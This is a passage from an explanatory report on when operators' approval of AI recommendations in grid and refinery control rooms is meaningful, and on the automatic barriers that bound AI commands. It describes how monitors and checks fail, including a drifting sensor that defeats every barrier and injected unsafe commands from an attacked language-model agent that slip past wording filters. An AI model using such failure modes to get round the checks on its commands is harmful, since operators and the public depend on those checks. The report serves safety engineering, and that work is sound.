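The most obvious weakness of this research is that the participants were students, not operators. Experienced operators know what a plant normally looks like and may notice a bad recommendation sooner. But Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices, and in teams as well as individuals. The pilots in the icing experiment also followed bad advice.

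A bigger problem is that short experiments cannot reproduce a year of reliable service. Faults were also far more frequent than in most control rooms. In Manzey and colleagues' first experiment, one occurred about every seven minutes, which would keep most people alert. If a real system gave wrong advice twice a year, an operator might accept hundreds of correct recommendations between errors, which could make complacency worse than in the laboratory.

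Other features of the experiments may exaggerate the problem. The students worked alone, with side tasks to distract them, and had to click to see every reading. Most operators can see the main readings all the time and ask a colleague for a second opinion. An operator who could cause an explosion also has a stronger reason to be careful than a student earning €70. On the other hand, a wrong diagnosis was easier to spot in AutoCAMS, where the readings clearly contradicted it, than at Marshall, where they fitted two explanations. It is hard to say whether these differences cancel out, so it would be unwise to apply a figure such as 43 per cent to a real control room.

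Studies of working operators have not established whether they notice wrong advice. Eight senior operators at TenneT tried GridOptions, for example, but encountered no bad plans. No published experiment appears to have given licensed grid, nuclear or refinery operators wrong advice from a language model and counted how many acted on it.

Operators using a language model might behave differently from the students in Berlin. The AutoCAMS aid gave a short diagnosis, while a language model can give reasons and answer questions. An operator might spot a false step in the reasoning, or might find a wrong answer more convincing because it comes with an explanation. In the formaldehyde experiment, participants who found the AI easier to understand also tended to be more aware of the plant, but the AI's advice was sound. A better test would give operators weeks of correct diagnoses, then give them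 the same wrong diagnosis with and without an explanation, and record what they did next.

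## When is an operator's approval more than a formality?

An operator's approval protects equipment only if the operator can notice a bad recommendation, refuse it and do something better in time. That requires enough time, independent information, competence, authority to refuse and a safe alternative. If any of these is missing, the software is in effect running the equipment, even if a person approves each action. Even with all five, approval can add mistakes, because operators sometimes reject good advice.

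### What an operator needs in order to refuse

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) sets four requirements for a person who oversees an AI system: the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to do the job properly. Time pressure weakens the first two. In a control room, meeting these requirements depends on practical details, as in the earlier example of the overloaded line, where software recommends moving 150 megawatts of generation from one end to the other.

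An operator's approval is more than a formality only if the operator has information that the software did not use. Someone who checks the recommendation against the same meter will miss that meter's errors, as TenneT's staff did in 2019 when they looked at frozen readings and found nothing unusual. HSE (2016) takes a similar view of alarms and does not count an operator as an independent layer of protection if the operator relies on the ordinary control system's sensor or has other demands on their time. For the overloaded line, a reading from the neighbouring company's meter would be a better check than a second look at the same screen.

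The operator also has to know the grid well enough to see when 150 megawatts is the wrong amount or the AI has chosen the wrong power station. Experience helps, but it has its own risks. According to *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, new operators reason slowly through unfamiliar situations and may miss new information while they concentrate. Experts decide faster, by intuition, but can be overconfident and overlook the detail that makes a case unusual.

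An operator's authority to refuse depends partly on rules. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) explains that reliability coordinators in the United States have the final say on the reliability of the grid. But formal authority means less if accepting takes one click and refusing takes a written justification and a call to a manager. Conflicting duties also weaken it, because an operator whose employer judges them on both cost and reliability has a reason to accept a cheap plan with a thin margin.

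Finally, an operator who refuses must have a workable alternative. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* uses the term "pseudo-options" for choices that only seem to make a difference, such as a stop button that does not work. A "reject" button is not much better if the line stays overloaded and the operator has no other plan. At Yokkaichi, operators have an alternative as long as they can still set the two valves by hand.

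### A time budget

The following figures are illustrative. A line can withstand an overload for 15 minutes. Data about the overload take 2 minutes to reach the software, which needs 1 minute to compute a recommendation. The remedy takes 5 minutes to work because power stations cannot change their output instantly.

time to decide = 15 − 2 − 1 − 5 = 7 minutes

Seven minutes may be enough for one recommendation. If four arrive together, the operator has 1 minute 45 seconds for each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the operator can check only two and must accept or reject the other two without checking them. Approving instructions in bulk leaves even less time for each one. A British engineer who spends half a minute on a list of 30 battery instructions has one second for each.

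This budget also assumes that the first remedy works. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, addresses a similar problem in its 2007 guidance on the manual actions operators take outside the control room during a fire. The NRC distinguishes feasible actions from reliable ones. An action is feasible if a crew can complete it in the time available, which the plant should show in a timed demonstration. It is reliable if different crews can do it repeatedly under varying conditions, with enough time left to recover from a slip.

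The overloaded line would probably pass the first test and fail the second. If the remedy fails, the operator needs another 2 minutes for the data to show it and 5 more for a second remedy. With the original 8 minutes, that uses all 15 and leaves no time to think.

Nuclear engineers work out in advance how much time operators have to act. In one analysis published by the NRC, they simulated accidents at a reactor to find the latest moment an operator could act and still meet the safety criteria, then compared the time available with the time the action takes. An American standard summarised by GlobalSpec, a catalogue of technical standards, gives criteria for deciding whether operators may carry out a safety action or the plant must automate it. An energy company could compare the time available with the time needed for each type of AI recommendation before deciding to rely on an operator's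 approval.

The deadline for a decision depends on the remedy as well as the fault. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* gives the example of an operator who starts work at 7:00 and sees two possible incidents in the forecast. The one expected around 9:00 has three remedies that would work after it happened. The one expected around 8:30 has only one, which must be used beforehand, and the operator has only a couple of minutes to decide. Software that listed problems by the time of the incident could hide that urgency. Listing them by the operator's deadline for deciding would be more useful.

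### When review adds more errors than it removes

Suppose an AI system gives wrong advice with probability p. The operator catches a share d of the wrong recommendations, but also rejects a share f of the good ones. If every rejected error leads to a correct action, and every rejected good recommendation leads to a wrong one, then:

error rate after review = p × (1 − d) + (1 − p) × f

Review therefore lowers the error rate only if p × d is greater than (1 − p) × f.

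Suppose that 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong (p), and that the operator catches 30 per cent of the wrong ones (d) and rejects 1 per cent of the good ones (f). Of 1,000 recommendations, 20 are wrong. The operator catches 6 and lets 14 through, but also rejects about 10 good ones, so errors rise from 20 to about 24, or 2.4 per cent. If the operator catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones instead, 4 get through and errors fall to about 14, or 1.4 per cent. The operator has to catch about half of the wrong recommendations for review not to add errors.

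The same operator's review can become harmful when the software improves. If the share of recommendations that are bad (p) falls below about 1 per cent while the operator still wrongly rejects 1 per cent of the good ones (f), review causes more errors than it prevents, even if the operator catches every bad recommendation.

Telling operators to be more suspicious usually raises both d and f, so it doesn't solve the problem. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, treat oversight as a problem of signal detection. In signal detection theory, which describes how people separate real signals from noise, a person who lowers their threshold for objecting catches more errors but also makes more false objections. If suspicion doubled d in the first example to 60 per cent but raised f to 4 per cent, the error rate would be 4.7 per cent. To raise d without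 raising f, the operator needs better information, more skill or more time.

*Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) reports an experiment in which language models reviewed answers. A model that reviewed its own answers detected more errors than any other reviewer, but it also rejected 35 per cent of the answers that were already correct, and accuracy did not improve significantly. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but did improve accuracy.

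The experiment also shows why the formula overstates the benefit of rejecting errors. Only 15 per cent of the self-reviewer's rejections led to a useful repair, compared with 43 per cent for the other reviewer. An operator who correctly refuses a plan may likewise replace it with another bad one. If the operator who catches 80 per cent of errors finds a correct alternative only half the time, the error rate after review is 2.2 per cent, slightly higher than with no review.

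It is hard to say where real control rooms fall. In the Berlin experiments f was close to zero, so checking helped even though the students missed many errors. But operators used to false alarms may have a much higher f.

Companies should be cautious about assuming a high d. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* says an alarm and an operator's response can reduce risk by a factor of up to 10, unless the company manages them as a safety instrumented system. Responding to an alarm differs from reviewing advice, but the figure is a useful comparison. To cut errors tenfold, an operator would have to catch at least 90 per cent of them and reject no good advice. In the Berlin experiments, groups that had never seen the aid fail caught about 80 per cent at best.

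### When one mistake costs more than the other

The formula so far treats all errors alike. If they differ in cost, review is worthwhile when:

p × d × cost of a bad action > (1 − p) × f × cost of refusing good advice + cost of the review

Suppose that approving a bad recommendation disconnects a line and costs £500,000, while refusing a good one costs £10,000 because a more expensive power station must run instead. Over 1,000 recommendations, the operator who catches only 30 per cent of errors prevents 6 bad actions, saving £3 million, and wrongly refuses about 10 good recommendations, costing about £100,000. Review is clearly worthwhile, even though it adds more errors than it prevents.

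The costs reverse when the line is close to its limit and the operator has no other remedy. Refusing good advice then disconnects the line, while accepting a bad recommendation wastes only £10,000. The same operator now saves £60,000 by refusing bad advice but causes losses of almost £5 million by refusing good advice. A safe alternative matters so much because a mistaken refusal then costs little.

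The level of confidence at which software should ask for approval depends on the costs of review and error. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a rule for software that reads financial documents, and the rule carries over easily to control systems. Review pays if the chance of an error is greater than the chance that an error remains after review, plus the cost of the review divided by the loss from an error. If a review costs £100 and leaves a 1 per cent chance of error, it pays when the software's chance of error is just above 1 per cent for a mistake that would cost £500,000, but only above 6 per cent for one that would cost £2,000.

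The paper notes that real reviewers differ in skill and that queues cause delay. In a control room, the delay may matter most. Sending every doubtful case to the operator as a precaution could recreate the queue of four recommendations that left too little time for any of them.

### Remedies and the time they take

Designers and managers have proposed many ways to make approval more effective, but several take up operators' time when operators have the least to spare.

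| Remedy | Evidence that it helps operators catch errors | Time it takes during an event |
|---|---|---|
| Several options with trade-offs | Argument; in use, but not tested with bad plans | Minutes |
| Stated uncertainty | Argument | Seconds for a warning flag, longer for a range |
| Warning that the model is out of its depth | Simulated grids, without human operators | None; it gives time if it comes early |
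| Operator's own judgement first | Argument | Often more than is available |
| Explanations | Indirect and mixed | Seconds to minutes |
| Decisions agreed in advance | Accepted practice for alarms, though people sometimes ignore them | None; it saves time |
| Practice with faulty advice | Experiments with students | None |
| Regular manual operation | Argument, and a small effect in students | None |
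| Extra staff | An established way to assess staffing, but not for AI advice | Time for briefing |

### Changing what the operator sees

Leyli-abadi and colleagues say that offering several plans, as GridOptions does, reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance. This is plausible because an operator who compares two plans has to think about how they differ. But nobody has yet published a test in which operators had to spot a bad plan among good ones. All the plans could also be based on the same wrong forecast.

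Comparing plans also takes time. It suits GridOptions, which produces its plans the evening before, but an operator who had to compare 30 plans within the seven-minute time budget would have 14 seconds for each. The assistant in *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* works far faster, but the operator still needs time to simulate the candidates. If each simulation took a minute, an operator with four overloads could test only one candidate per overload.

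More guidance can also confuse operators. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes 92 people running the simulated formaldehyde plant, one group of them with AI advice. Some participants tried to follow both the AI and the written procedure, thought the two conflicted, and stopped using the AI. Others turned to it mainly when they had no time to work through the procedure. If operators do the same, they will rely on the AI mainly when they have little time to check its advice.

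Stating how uncertain a recommendation is could show operators where to spend their time. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) warns that this works only if operators interpret the uncertainty correctly. It recommends involving them in development or training them, or else adding a layer that flags unreliable estimates. A flag is quicker to read than a probability range and requires less training.

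The paper also advises operators to respond to high uncertainty by triggering a safety barrier. This advice makes sense for a hydrogen leak, where a needless shutdown reduces output but leaves the plant safe. It is less helpful on a power grid, which has no equivalent safe state.

The stated uncertainty also has to apply to the whole decision. If a switching plan depends on ten flow estimates, each with an independent 99 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 90 per cent. A screen that showed "99 per cent" beside each line would make the plan look safer than it is. According to Leyli-abadi and colleagues, GridOptions still needs measures of uncertainty. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* reports that AINETUS, the grid assistant from the AI4REALNET project, includes components for measuring uncertainty.

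Adding a person and an explanation does not guarantee a better result either. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (Tong, 2026) argues that a good explanation helps people understand what a system is trying to do, where it tends to go wrong and when they need to step in. But it also reports that teams of people and AI tend to make worse decisions than AI alone.

The most useful explanations are probably those an operator can test quickly. If the system recommends moving 150 megawatts because a line is 60 megawatts over its limit and each megawatt moved reduces the line's load by 0.4, the operator can check the arithmetic and question the 0.4. A reassuring explanation such as "This is the best plan, based on similar past events" gives the operator nothing to check.

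A stronger safeguard against being swayed by the software is to have operators decide before they see its answer. Leyli-abadi and colleagues propose something close to this for GridOptions, where operators could enter their own plan and compare it with the recommended ones. They also propose that the software alert operators when it recommends an action it has never proposed before. GridOptions had neither feature when they wrote. Forming a plan first would suit day-ahead work and training, but operators with 1 minute 45 seconds per decision would not have time for it.

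### Warning the operator early

In an emergency, a warning that the model may soon fail would be more useful than an explanation, if it came early enough. Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, tested this in a competition for programs that run a simulated grid. Overloaded lines in the simulator disconnect after about 15 minutes. The organisers set the ideal warning at 35 minutes before a blackout, to give an operator time for a proper study. They accepted warnings between 60 and 10 minutes ahead and considered any after that too late to be useful.

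If a warning came 35 minutes before the line disconnects and 5 minutes were reserved for the remedy, the operator would have 30 minutes for one decision, or 7.5 minutes for each of four.

To discourage constant warnings, the organisers gave each program an "attention budget". Each warning used one point, and the budget recovered by 1.5 points a day, up to a maximum of three. Over 24 simulated weeks, the two best programs each failed eight times. One gave a valid warning before five of its failures and the other before four. For the first program's other three failures, its best warning came only ten minutes ahead.

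Useful warnings were also harder to design for better programs. Marot and colleagues tried a simple rule that raised an alarm when one line was out of service and another was overloaded, then extended it to simulate the loss of further lines. The extended rule gave valid warnings in 21 of 24 scenarios when the program running the grid did nothing, but in only 13 when the program was good at repairing overloads. The rule could not identify which overloads the program would fix, so it wasted warnings on problems that were about to disappear.

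No human operators took part, and a budget of three points is a crude model of attention. But the result is a reason to doubt that a capable model will come with an equally capable warning system. The AINETUS project plans a narrower warning that tells operators when gaps in the data prevent the software from working autonomously, and such gaps should be easier to detect than a bad plan.

### Preparing before the event

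Operators can also save time by making some decisions in advance. HSE's *Why is alarm management an issue?* says that every alarm should have a defined response, and should sound early enough for the operator to carry it out. The same principle could apply to AI advice. For the overloaded line, the company might set rules beforehand so that the operator only has to recognise the situation. These could let operators approve moves of up to 200 megawatts after one independent check, but require them to disconnect some demand if nothing has worked after eight minutes.

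Such rules work only if people follow them under pressure. At Marshall, controllers exceeded Enbridge's ten-minute limit. In the hardest scenario that Amazu and colleagues describe, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, but they all responded to other alarms too. The company should also decide in advance what operators do when the AI and the written procedure disagree.

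Practice with faulty advice has the best experimental support of these remedies, and it takes no time during an emergency. But in the Berlin experiments, practice with missed alarms did not help participants with wrong diagnoses, so training should include each kind of failure operators might face, such as wrong diagnoses, missing alarms, outdated readings and plans that look workable but aren't. Since nobody knows how long the effect lasts in daily work, companies would need to repeat the training and test the results. The consultancy Process Improvement Institute (2026) recommends both repeated training and testing for operators whose response to an alarm counts as a layer of protection.

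Regular manual operation addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge described. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) presents this loss as a threat to human oversight of AI. *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators* recommends that operators train regularly and solve problems by hand. The evidence for manual operation is mostly argument, but the lost savings are easy to estimate. Suppose a plant has five crews and about 60 shifts a month. If each crew runs a column by hand for one shift a month, the plant gives up about 8 per cent of what the AI saves. If the plant schedules only one manual shift a month in total, each crew practises once every five months. Simulators can cover emergencies that would be too dangerous to practise on real equipment.

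Extra staff can help if they divide the work. With two operators, each of the four recommendations gets 3 minutes 30 seconds instead of 1 minute 45 seconds. The Energy Institute's *Safe staffing arrangements*, a guide to assessing whether a plant has enough people, tests staffing against hazardous incidents because they combine high workload with the need for a fast response. A company that cuts staff because AI has reduced routine work should likewise test whether the remaining staff could handle an emergency in which the AI has failed.

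Having two people check the same recommendation is less clearly useful. Suppose each catches 80 per cent of errors and wrongly rejects 1 per cent of good advice, and either can refuse. If they judge independently, together they catch 96 per cent of errors but reject about 2 per cent of good advice. If 2 per cent of recommendations are wrong, the pair makes the wrong decision about 2 per cent of the time, which is no better than having no review and worse than having one reviewer. A second check makes sense when a bad action would do far more harm than a refusal, but not as a routine.

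### How to audit approval

A company cannot tell from a list of approvals whether operators checked what they approved. *How to Test for Compliance* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes a choice between checklists, which are simple but may be ineffective, and experiments, which reveal more but take more resources. A checklist can confirm that the screen has a "reject" button, but the company has to measure d and f to find out whether operators use it well.

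The most direct method is for auditors to insert recommendations they know to be wrong and record how many the operators reject. They can do this safely in a simulator, or on live screens during quiet periods if a separate block stops the planted instructions from reaching equipment. They should also leave out some warnings, since operators who catch wrong advice may still miss a problem that the software does not flag.

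Small audits give only rough estimates. If operators catch 16 of 20 planted errors, their true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 56 to 94 per cent. That result is enough to rule out a rate of 30 per cent, but not to tell a good crew from an excellent one. Auditors also need to include correct recommendations, because an operator who refuses everything would catch every planted error.

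Planting errors can change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a language model checked AI-written drafts, some of which contained planted errors. When 30 per cent of the drafts were wrong but the researchers told the model that only 3 per cent were, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft than when they told it the truth. Nine lookups were enough to find every planted error. People may not behave like this model, but operators who expect frequent planted errors could also check more. The audit would then overstate how carefully they normally check, though the extra checking might be a good reason to keep planting errors.

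Review times are easier to collect. If a proper check requires a 90-second simulation and the operator approved after five seconds, the operator did not run it. Averages can hide such approvals. The model in *Counting the Bandages* checked either nothing or everything in almost every review, so its average number of checks described hardly any of its reviews. Auditors should look at the spread of times, and at how that spread changes when several recommendations arrive together. Long review times are less conclusive, because some of the Berlin students opened every relevant reading and still missed the error.

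The third measure is the quality of overrides. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (2025) describes a planned system for a particle detector at CERN that would collect much of the necessary data. The system would log every operator command beside the AI's recommendation, and operators would rate each suggestion as correct, partially correct or incorrect. These ratings would be a useful start, but operators would be judging their own decisions. To avoid this, a grid company could replay a sample of accepted and rejected recommendations in a simulator and ask engineers who do not know what the operator chose to judge which action was better.

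Auditors have to judge the refusals themselves as well as their results. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the self-reviewer wrongly rejected 18 correct answers, but 15 survived because the model revising them made no change. The model changed the other three to wrong answers. Counting only those three would understate how poor the reviewer was. Similarly, a control room may look safe because a colleague quietly corrects one operator's bad refusals, but that protection is gone when the colleague is on leave.

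Someone other than the operator has to act on these findings. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from oversight of the whole system, in which people examine results over days or weeks and can retrain the model or redesign the task. If an audit finds that operators approve advice after five seconds whenever four recommendations arrive at once, telling them to be more careful will not give them more time to check each one.

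### Does approval mainly shift the blame?

Some researchers think human approval does more to protect companies than the public. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without specifying what the human can do. They quote Green's argument that oversight policies let government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and avoid responsibility for the harm.

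This could happen in a control room. Suppose an operator has 1 minute 45 seconds to judge a recommendation, sees only the data the software used, and has no other plan. The operator approves it and a line disconnects. The log records the operator's name and the time of approval, but not who decided to send four recommendations at once or to cut the number of operators. Gaube and colleagues call such an arrangement an illusion of control, because it gives people responsibility without the means to prevent harm.

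Wilson and colleagues also cite Vaccaro and colleagues' review of more than 100 studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than whichever of the two performed better alone. Working together tended to reduce performance where the AI was better than the people, and to improve it where the AI was not. The value-of-review formula suggests one possible reason, which is that better software leaves fewer errors for operators to catch, while they may still reject good advice.

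The main reply is that these objections apply to approval without the conditions that make it work. An operator who reviews a plan the evening before, with several alternatives and a simulator to test them, can realistically refuse it. Vaccaro's comparison is also demanding, because it measures the combination of person and software against the better of the two. A company often does not know in advance which will be better in a particular case, and a combination that loses to the better one may still beat the one the company would otherwise have used. An average over many tasks also gives little weight to a rare error that could destroy a compressor.

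Wilson and colleagues accept that the phrase fits some control systems, in which sensors send information to a person, who sends instructions back to equipment. Their criticism mainly concerns software that helps make decisions about people. An energy control room has such a loop, but the operator may not have enough time to use it.

The blame argument therefore works best as a test of particular arrangements. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* holds that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if they have the power, knowledge and self-control to do so. By that standard, the operator with 1 minute 45 seconds and no alternative is not to blame for the disconnected line, but the people who designed the arrangement may be. Legal responsibility can differ. If a company cannot show that its operators catch bad advice, it should not count their approval as a safeguard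 and should design the system as if the software acted alone.

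## What keeps AI within safe limits when people cannot react in time?

When an operator has no time to check a command, safety depends on automatic barriers between the AI and the equipment. These barriers check the AI's data, limit its commands, simulate their effects, switch to a simpler controller when the plant nears a limit and, as a last resort, shut the plant down. Every barrier misses some problems, and one faulty sensor can defeat several barriers at once. Testing cannot make up for weak barriers, because it takes more than three years of failure-free operation to show that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 hours.

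### One command and five barriers

Take the refinery furnace again, with illustrative figures. If fuel and oil flow are percentages of their normal rates, the oil leaves the furnace at:

outlet temperature in °C = 220 + 150 × (fuel ÷ flow)

The oil flow and fuel supply to a refinery furnace are both at 90 per cent, so the oil leaves at 370°C. The operating limit is 390°C, and the safety instrumented system shuts off the fuel at 420°C. The refinery is short of crude, and the AI proposes cutting the oil flow to 75 per cent while raising the fuel to 95 per cent. That would heat the oil to 410°C, and coke would start to build up in the furnace tubes.

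Whether anything stops the command depends on the temperature sensor:

| Barrier | Test | If the sensor is right | If the sensor reads 20°C low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input check | Is the reading plausible? | Passes 370°C | Passes 350°C |
| Bounds | Are fuel and flow each between 70 and 110 per cent? | Passes | Passes |
| Physical model | Will the outlet stay below 390°C? | Predicts 410°C and blocks the command | Predicts 385°C and passes it |
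| Backup controller | Has the reading reached 395°C? | Not needed | Reading levels off at 390°C, so no action |
| Safety system with its own sensor | Has the temperature reached 420°C? | Not needed | Temperature levels off at 410°C, so no action |

With the faulty sensor, every barrier works as designed and the furnace still runs 20 degrees too hot. The input check flags readings that are missing, out of range or changing faster than a furnace can. A sensor that has drifted by 2 degrees a month for ten months passes all these tests. The physical model also misses the error because engineers tuned it to the same sensor, so it contains 130 where the true figure is 150.

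A second sensor would reveal the drift. The safety system already has one, and the control system can compare its own reading with that sensor's if data flows only out of the safety system.

The safety system does not prevent harm from conditions that stay below its trip point. It also gives less protection if the AI relies on it too often. In the earlier example, ordinary control failed once in ten years, and both ordinary control and the safety system failed together about once in a thousand years. If an AI running close to the limits needed the same safety system every month, both would fail together about once in eight years.

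### Bounds on settings and their speed

Fixed bounds are easy to test and do not depend on what the AI has learned, but they usually treat each setting separately, so they can allow unsafe combinations. For example, running fuel and flow both at 95 per cent is safe, as is running both at 75 per cent, but fuel at 95 per cent with flow at 75 per cent overheats the oil.

A limit on the ratio of fuel to flow would have blocked the command without using the faulty sensor. The highest safe ratio is about 1.13, and the command's ratio is 1.27. But engineers have to identify in advance which combinations of settings need a limit, and ten settings make 45 pairs, not counting groups of three.

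Separate controllers can create the same problem on a grid. In one task in *PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of simulated grids for testing learned controllers, six controllers adjust demand at different places, and each affects voltages elsewhere. The task rewards reducing energy losses, but doing so often pushes voltages towards the edge of the permitted band. Adjustments that are each harmless locally could together push some voltage outside that band.

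Limits on the rate of change give other barriers time to work. If the flow can fall by only 1 percentage point a minute, the AI's command takes 15 minutes to complete. But the furnace still ends up at 410°C, and a point a minute adds up to 60 points in an hour. A rate limit therefore also needs a bound on the total change. The rate limit should usually apply in only one direction, so that a limit on adding fuel quickly doesn't prevent anyone from cutting it quickly.

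### Simulating a command before sending it

A physical model can test settings in combination. *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) describes such a check for a simulated distillation column. A language model proposes purity targets every five minutes, and a conventional controller moves the valves. Before accepting new targets, the check copies the column's current state, simulates the next 30 minutes and compares the result with nine limits on purity, liquid levels, flows and valves. If the simulation breaks any limit, the column keeps the last accepted targets.

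In some runs, the language model stopped holding the column to the required purity. Under one set of conditions, a check on the model's proposals cut the largest accumulated error from 11.5 to 0.77, compared with about 0.38 for conventional control. The check limited the error but did not return the column to the required purity. It also missed the start of the problem, when each proposal still looked safe over 30 minutes. Changing one line of the model's instructions worked better, reducing affected runs from six in ten to none.

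In a larger set of runs, the check intervened 590 times, 534 of them when the required purity was exactly at a safety limit. The slightest deviation then counted as a breach, so the check could block sensible proposals as well as harmful ones. Engineers need to leave room between the target and the limit, or operators will be tempted to switch the check off.

These results overstate how well the check would work on a real column, because its model was an exact copy of the simulated one. The check also assumed that the incoming feed would stay constant for the 30 minutes. A real column gets dirty, its feed varies, and no model matches it exactly.

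### Checking a command on the grid

The equivalent check on a grid starts with a power flow calculation, which works out the voltages and flows at one moment from the generation, the demand and the lines in service. A contingency analysis then repeats the calculation with each piece of equipment removed in turn, to test the N-1 standard.

Suppose three identical lines, each rated at 500 megawatts, carry 900 megawatts between them, and an AI proposes raising the total to 1,200. The power flow calculation shows 400 megawatts on each line, which is within its rating. The contingency analysis shows that if one line fails, the other two must carry 600 each, which is above their rating. The highest safe total is therefore 1,000 megawatts. A grid with 186 lines needs 186 such calculations to test every single-line failure and 17,205 to test every pair, so operators do not normally test all the pairs.

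Control rooms already run these checks. *High Value Opportunities to Advance Automation in Electric Grid Control Rooms* (Cassiadoro, Kincic and colleagues, 2021) lists real-time contingency analysis among operators' critical tools, along with the state estimator, which supplies the estimate of grid conditions that the analysis starts from. If that estimate is out of date, the analysis tests past conditions instead of current ones, as could have happened in Ohio in 2003.

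Huang, Kapoor and Louise (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Automated Power System Studies and Grid Connection Assessment*, check how AI agents reach their answers, because a correct number could come from memory or from the wrong study. In their own agent, established solvers do the calculations. In their tests, an agent earns full marks only if its records show that it ran the right study on the right state of the grid. An automatic check on live commands should also record which study it ran and which state of the grid it used.

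*TwinGridShield* (Rafy, 2026) best demonstrates what a physical check adds. It simulated a grid with 14 connection points and a command source designed to issue unsafe commands. In 500 trials representing an attack on a language-model agent, the source issued 421 unsafe commands, such as disconnecting a line that other lines could not replace. A check on format and permitted ranges stopped none of them, and a filter for suspicious wording in the agent's instructions let 210 through. The physical check, which calculated power flow, stopped all 421 and blocked no safe commands in separate trials without an attack. It typically took less than a millisecond.

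That perfect score depends on the model being accurate, because Rafy used the same model to decide which commands were unsafe. When the real line ratings were 5 per cent lower than those in the model, the check passed 10 per cent of unsafe commands. When they were 20 per cent lower, it passed 30 per cent. With errors of up to 20 per cent in measured demand, it passed only about 6 per cent, because errors at different places partly cancelled out. Holding flows to 80 per cent of the modelled ratings would protect against the ratings error, but would give up a fifth of the grid's capacity.

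Rafy's check used a simplified power flow calculation that leaves out voltage, so it could not have shown Spanish operators in 2025 that their measures against the swings were raising the voltage. It also did not test the loss of another component, or a series of commands that are safe one at a time but might be unsafe together.

### A simpler controller in reserve

In runtime assurance, a monitor watches the process and gives control to a simpler, trusted controller before the process reaches a limit. This takeover is needed because blocking a command is not enough if the plant is already approaching the limit. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the classic version, the Simplex architecture. Engineers verify the monitor, the switch and the backup controller, but do not have to verify the complex controller that normally runs the process. For example, one aircraft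 system takes over and performs a fixed roll-and-pull manoeuvre to keep the aircraft from hitting the ground.

The monitor has to act early enough for the backup to work. Suppose a cut in fuel takes three minutes to affect the furnace's outlet temperature. With the AI's changes limited to 1 point a minute, the temperature is rising by about 2 degrees a minute when it reaches 395°C. If the backup takes over then, the temperature peaks at about 401°C. If the temperature were rising by 10 degrees a minute at that point, it would be on course for 425°C, and the safety system would shut the furnace down before it got there. Engineers therefore have to set the rate limit and the takeover point together.

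Engineers need a separate rule for returning control to the AI. If the AI resumed at 394°C, control might switch back and forth between the two controllers every few minutes. Requiring the reading to stay below 380°C for half an hour first would prevent this.

A gentler alternative is a safety filter, which changes the AI's command only as much as safety requires. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) describes a supervisory program that accepts a learned action only if it meets set conditions for stability and safety, and otherwise switches to a conventional controller. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that either kind of filter can fail along with the AI if both use the same corrupted data. The furnace's backup fails this way when the sensor reads low.

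On a grid, it is harder to find a backup action that is always safe. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) simulated the loss of a line. A learned controller alone let the most heavily loaded line reach 121 per cent of its limit on average. With a "shield" that rejected unsafe actions, the figure was still 114 per cent. The paper is an unfinished draft that describes the shield in more than one way, so its exact figures deserve little weight. A plausible reason for the remaining overload is that, in one of those descriptions, the shield replaced rejected actions with doing nothing, which does not relieve a line that is already overloaded.

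### Can AI learn to respect the limits?

Safe reinforcement learning is meant to teach the AI the limits during training, so that it seldom proposes an action the barriers need to stop. The simplest method is to subtract a penalty from the AI's score whenever it crosses a limit. *A Human-AI Teaming Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Based Voltage Regulation* (2026) explains why the penalty is hard to set. If it is too small, the AI keeps crossing the limit, and if it is too large, the AI becomes overcautious.

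Suppose running close to a limit earns an extra £200 an hour and carries a 1 per cent chance each hour of crossing it. A £10,000 penalty for crossing costs an average of £100 an hour, so the program learns to take the risk. A £50,000 penalty costs an average of £500 an hour, so it learns to stay away from the limit. However large the penalty, the program never learns to treat the limit as absolute, because it only compares the average penalty with the extra earnings.

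Other methods adjust the penalty during training, or move each forbidden action to the nearest permitted one. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) notes that even the second approach gives no firm guarantee without a fallback. In one system it reviews, the largest remaining voltage violation was about 1 per cent of the normal voltage, which was tolerable.

Recent tests show that AI control of power grids still has far to go. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of simulated tasks developed with grid operators. An AI controller has to keep a grid running for a month in five-minute steps, and a run ends early if part of the grid is cut off or demand goes unmet. The table gives the average share of the month that controllers trained with PPO, a widely used learning method, kept the grid running by changing how lines were connected.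 The right-hand column gives the results when a simple rule made the controller leave the grid alone, or restore its usual layout, whenever no line was close to its limit.

| Simulated grid | PPO alone | PPO with the better rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% |
| 36 substations, with unexpected line failures | 6% | 29% |
| 118 substations, with planned maintenance | 7% | 18% |
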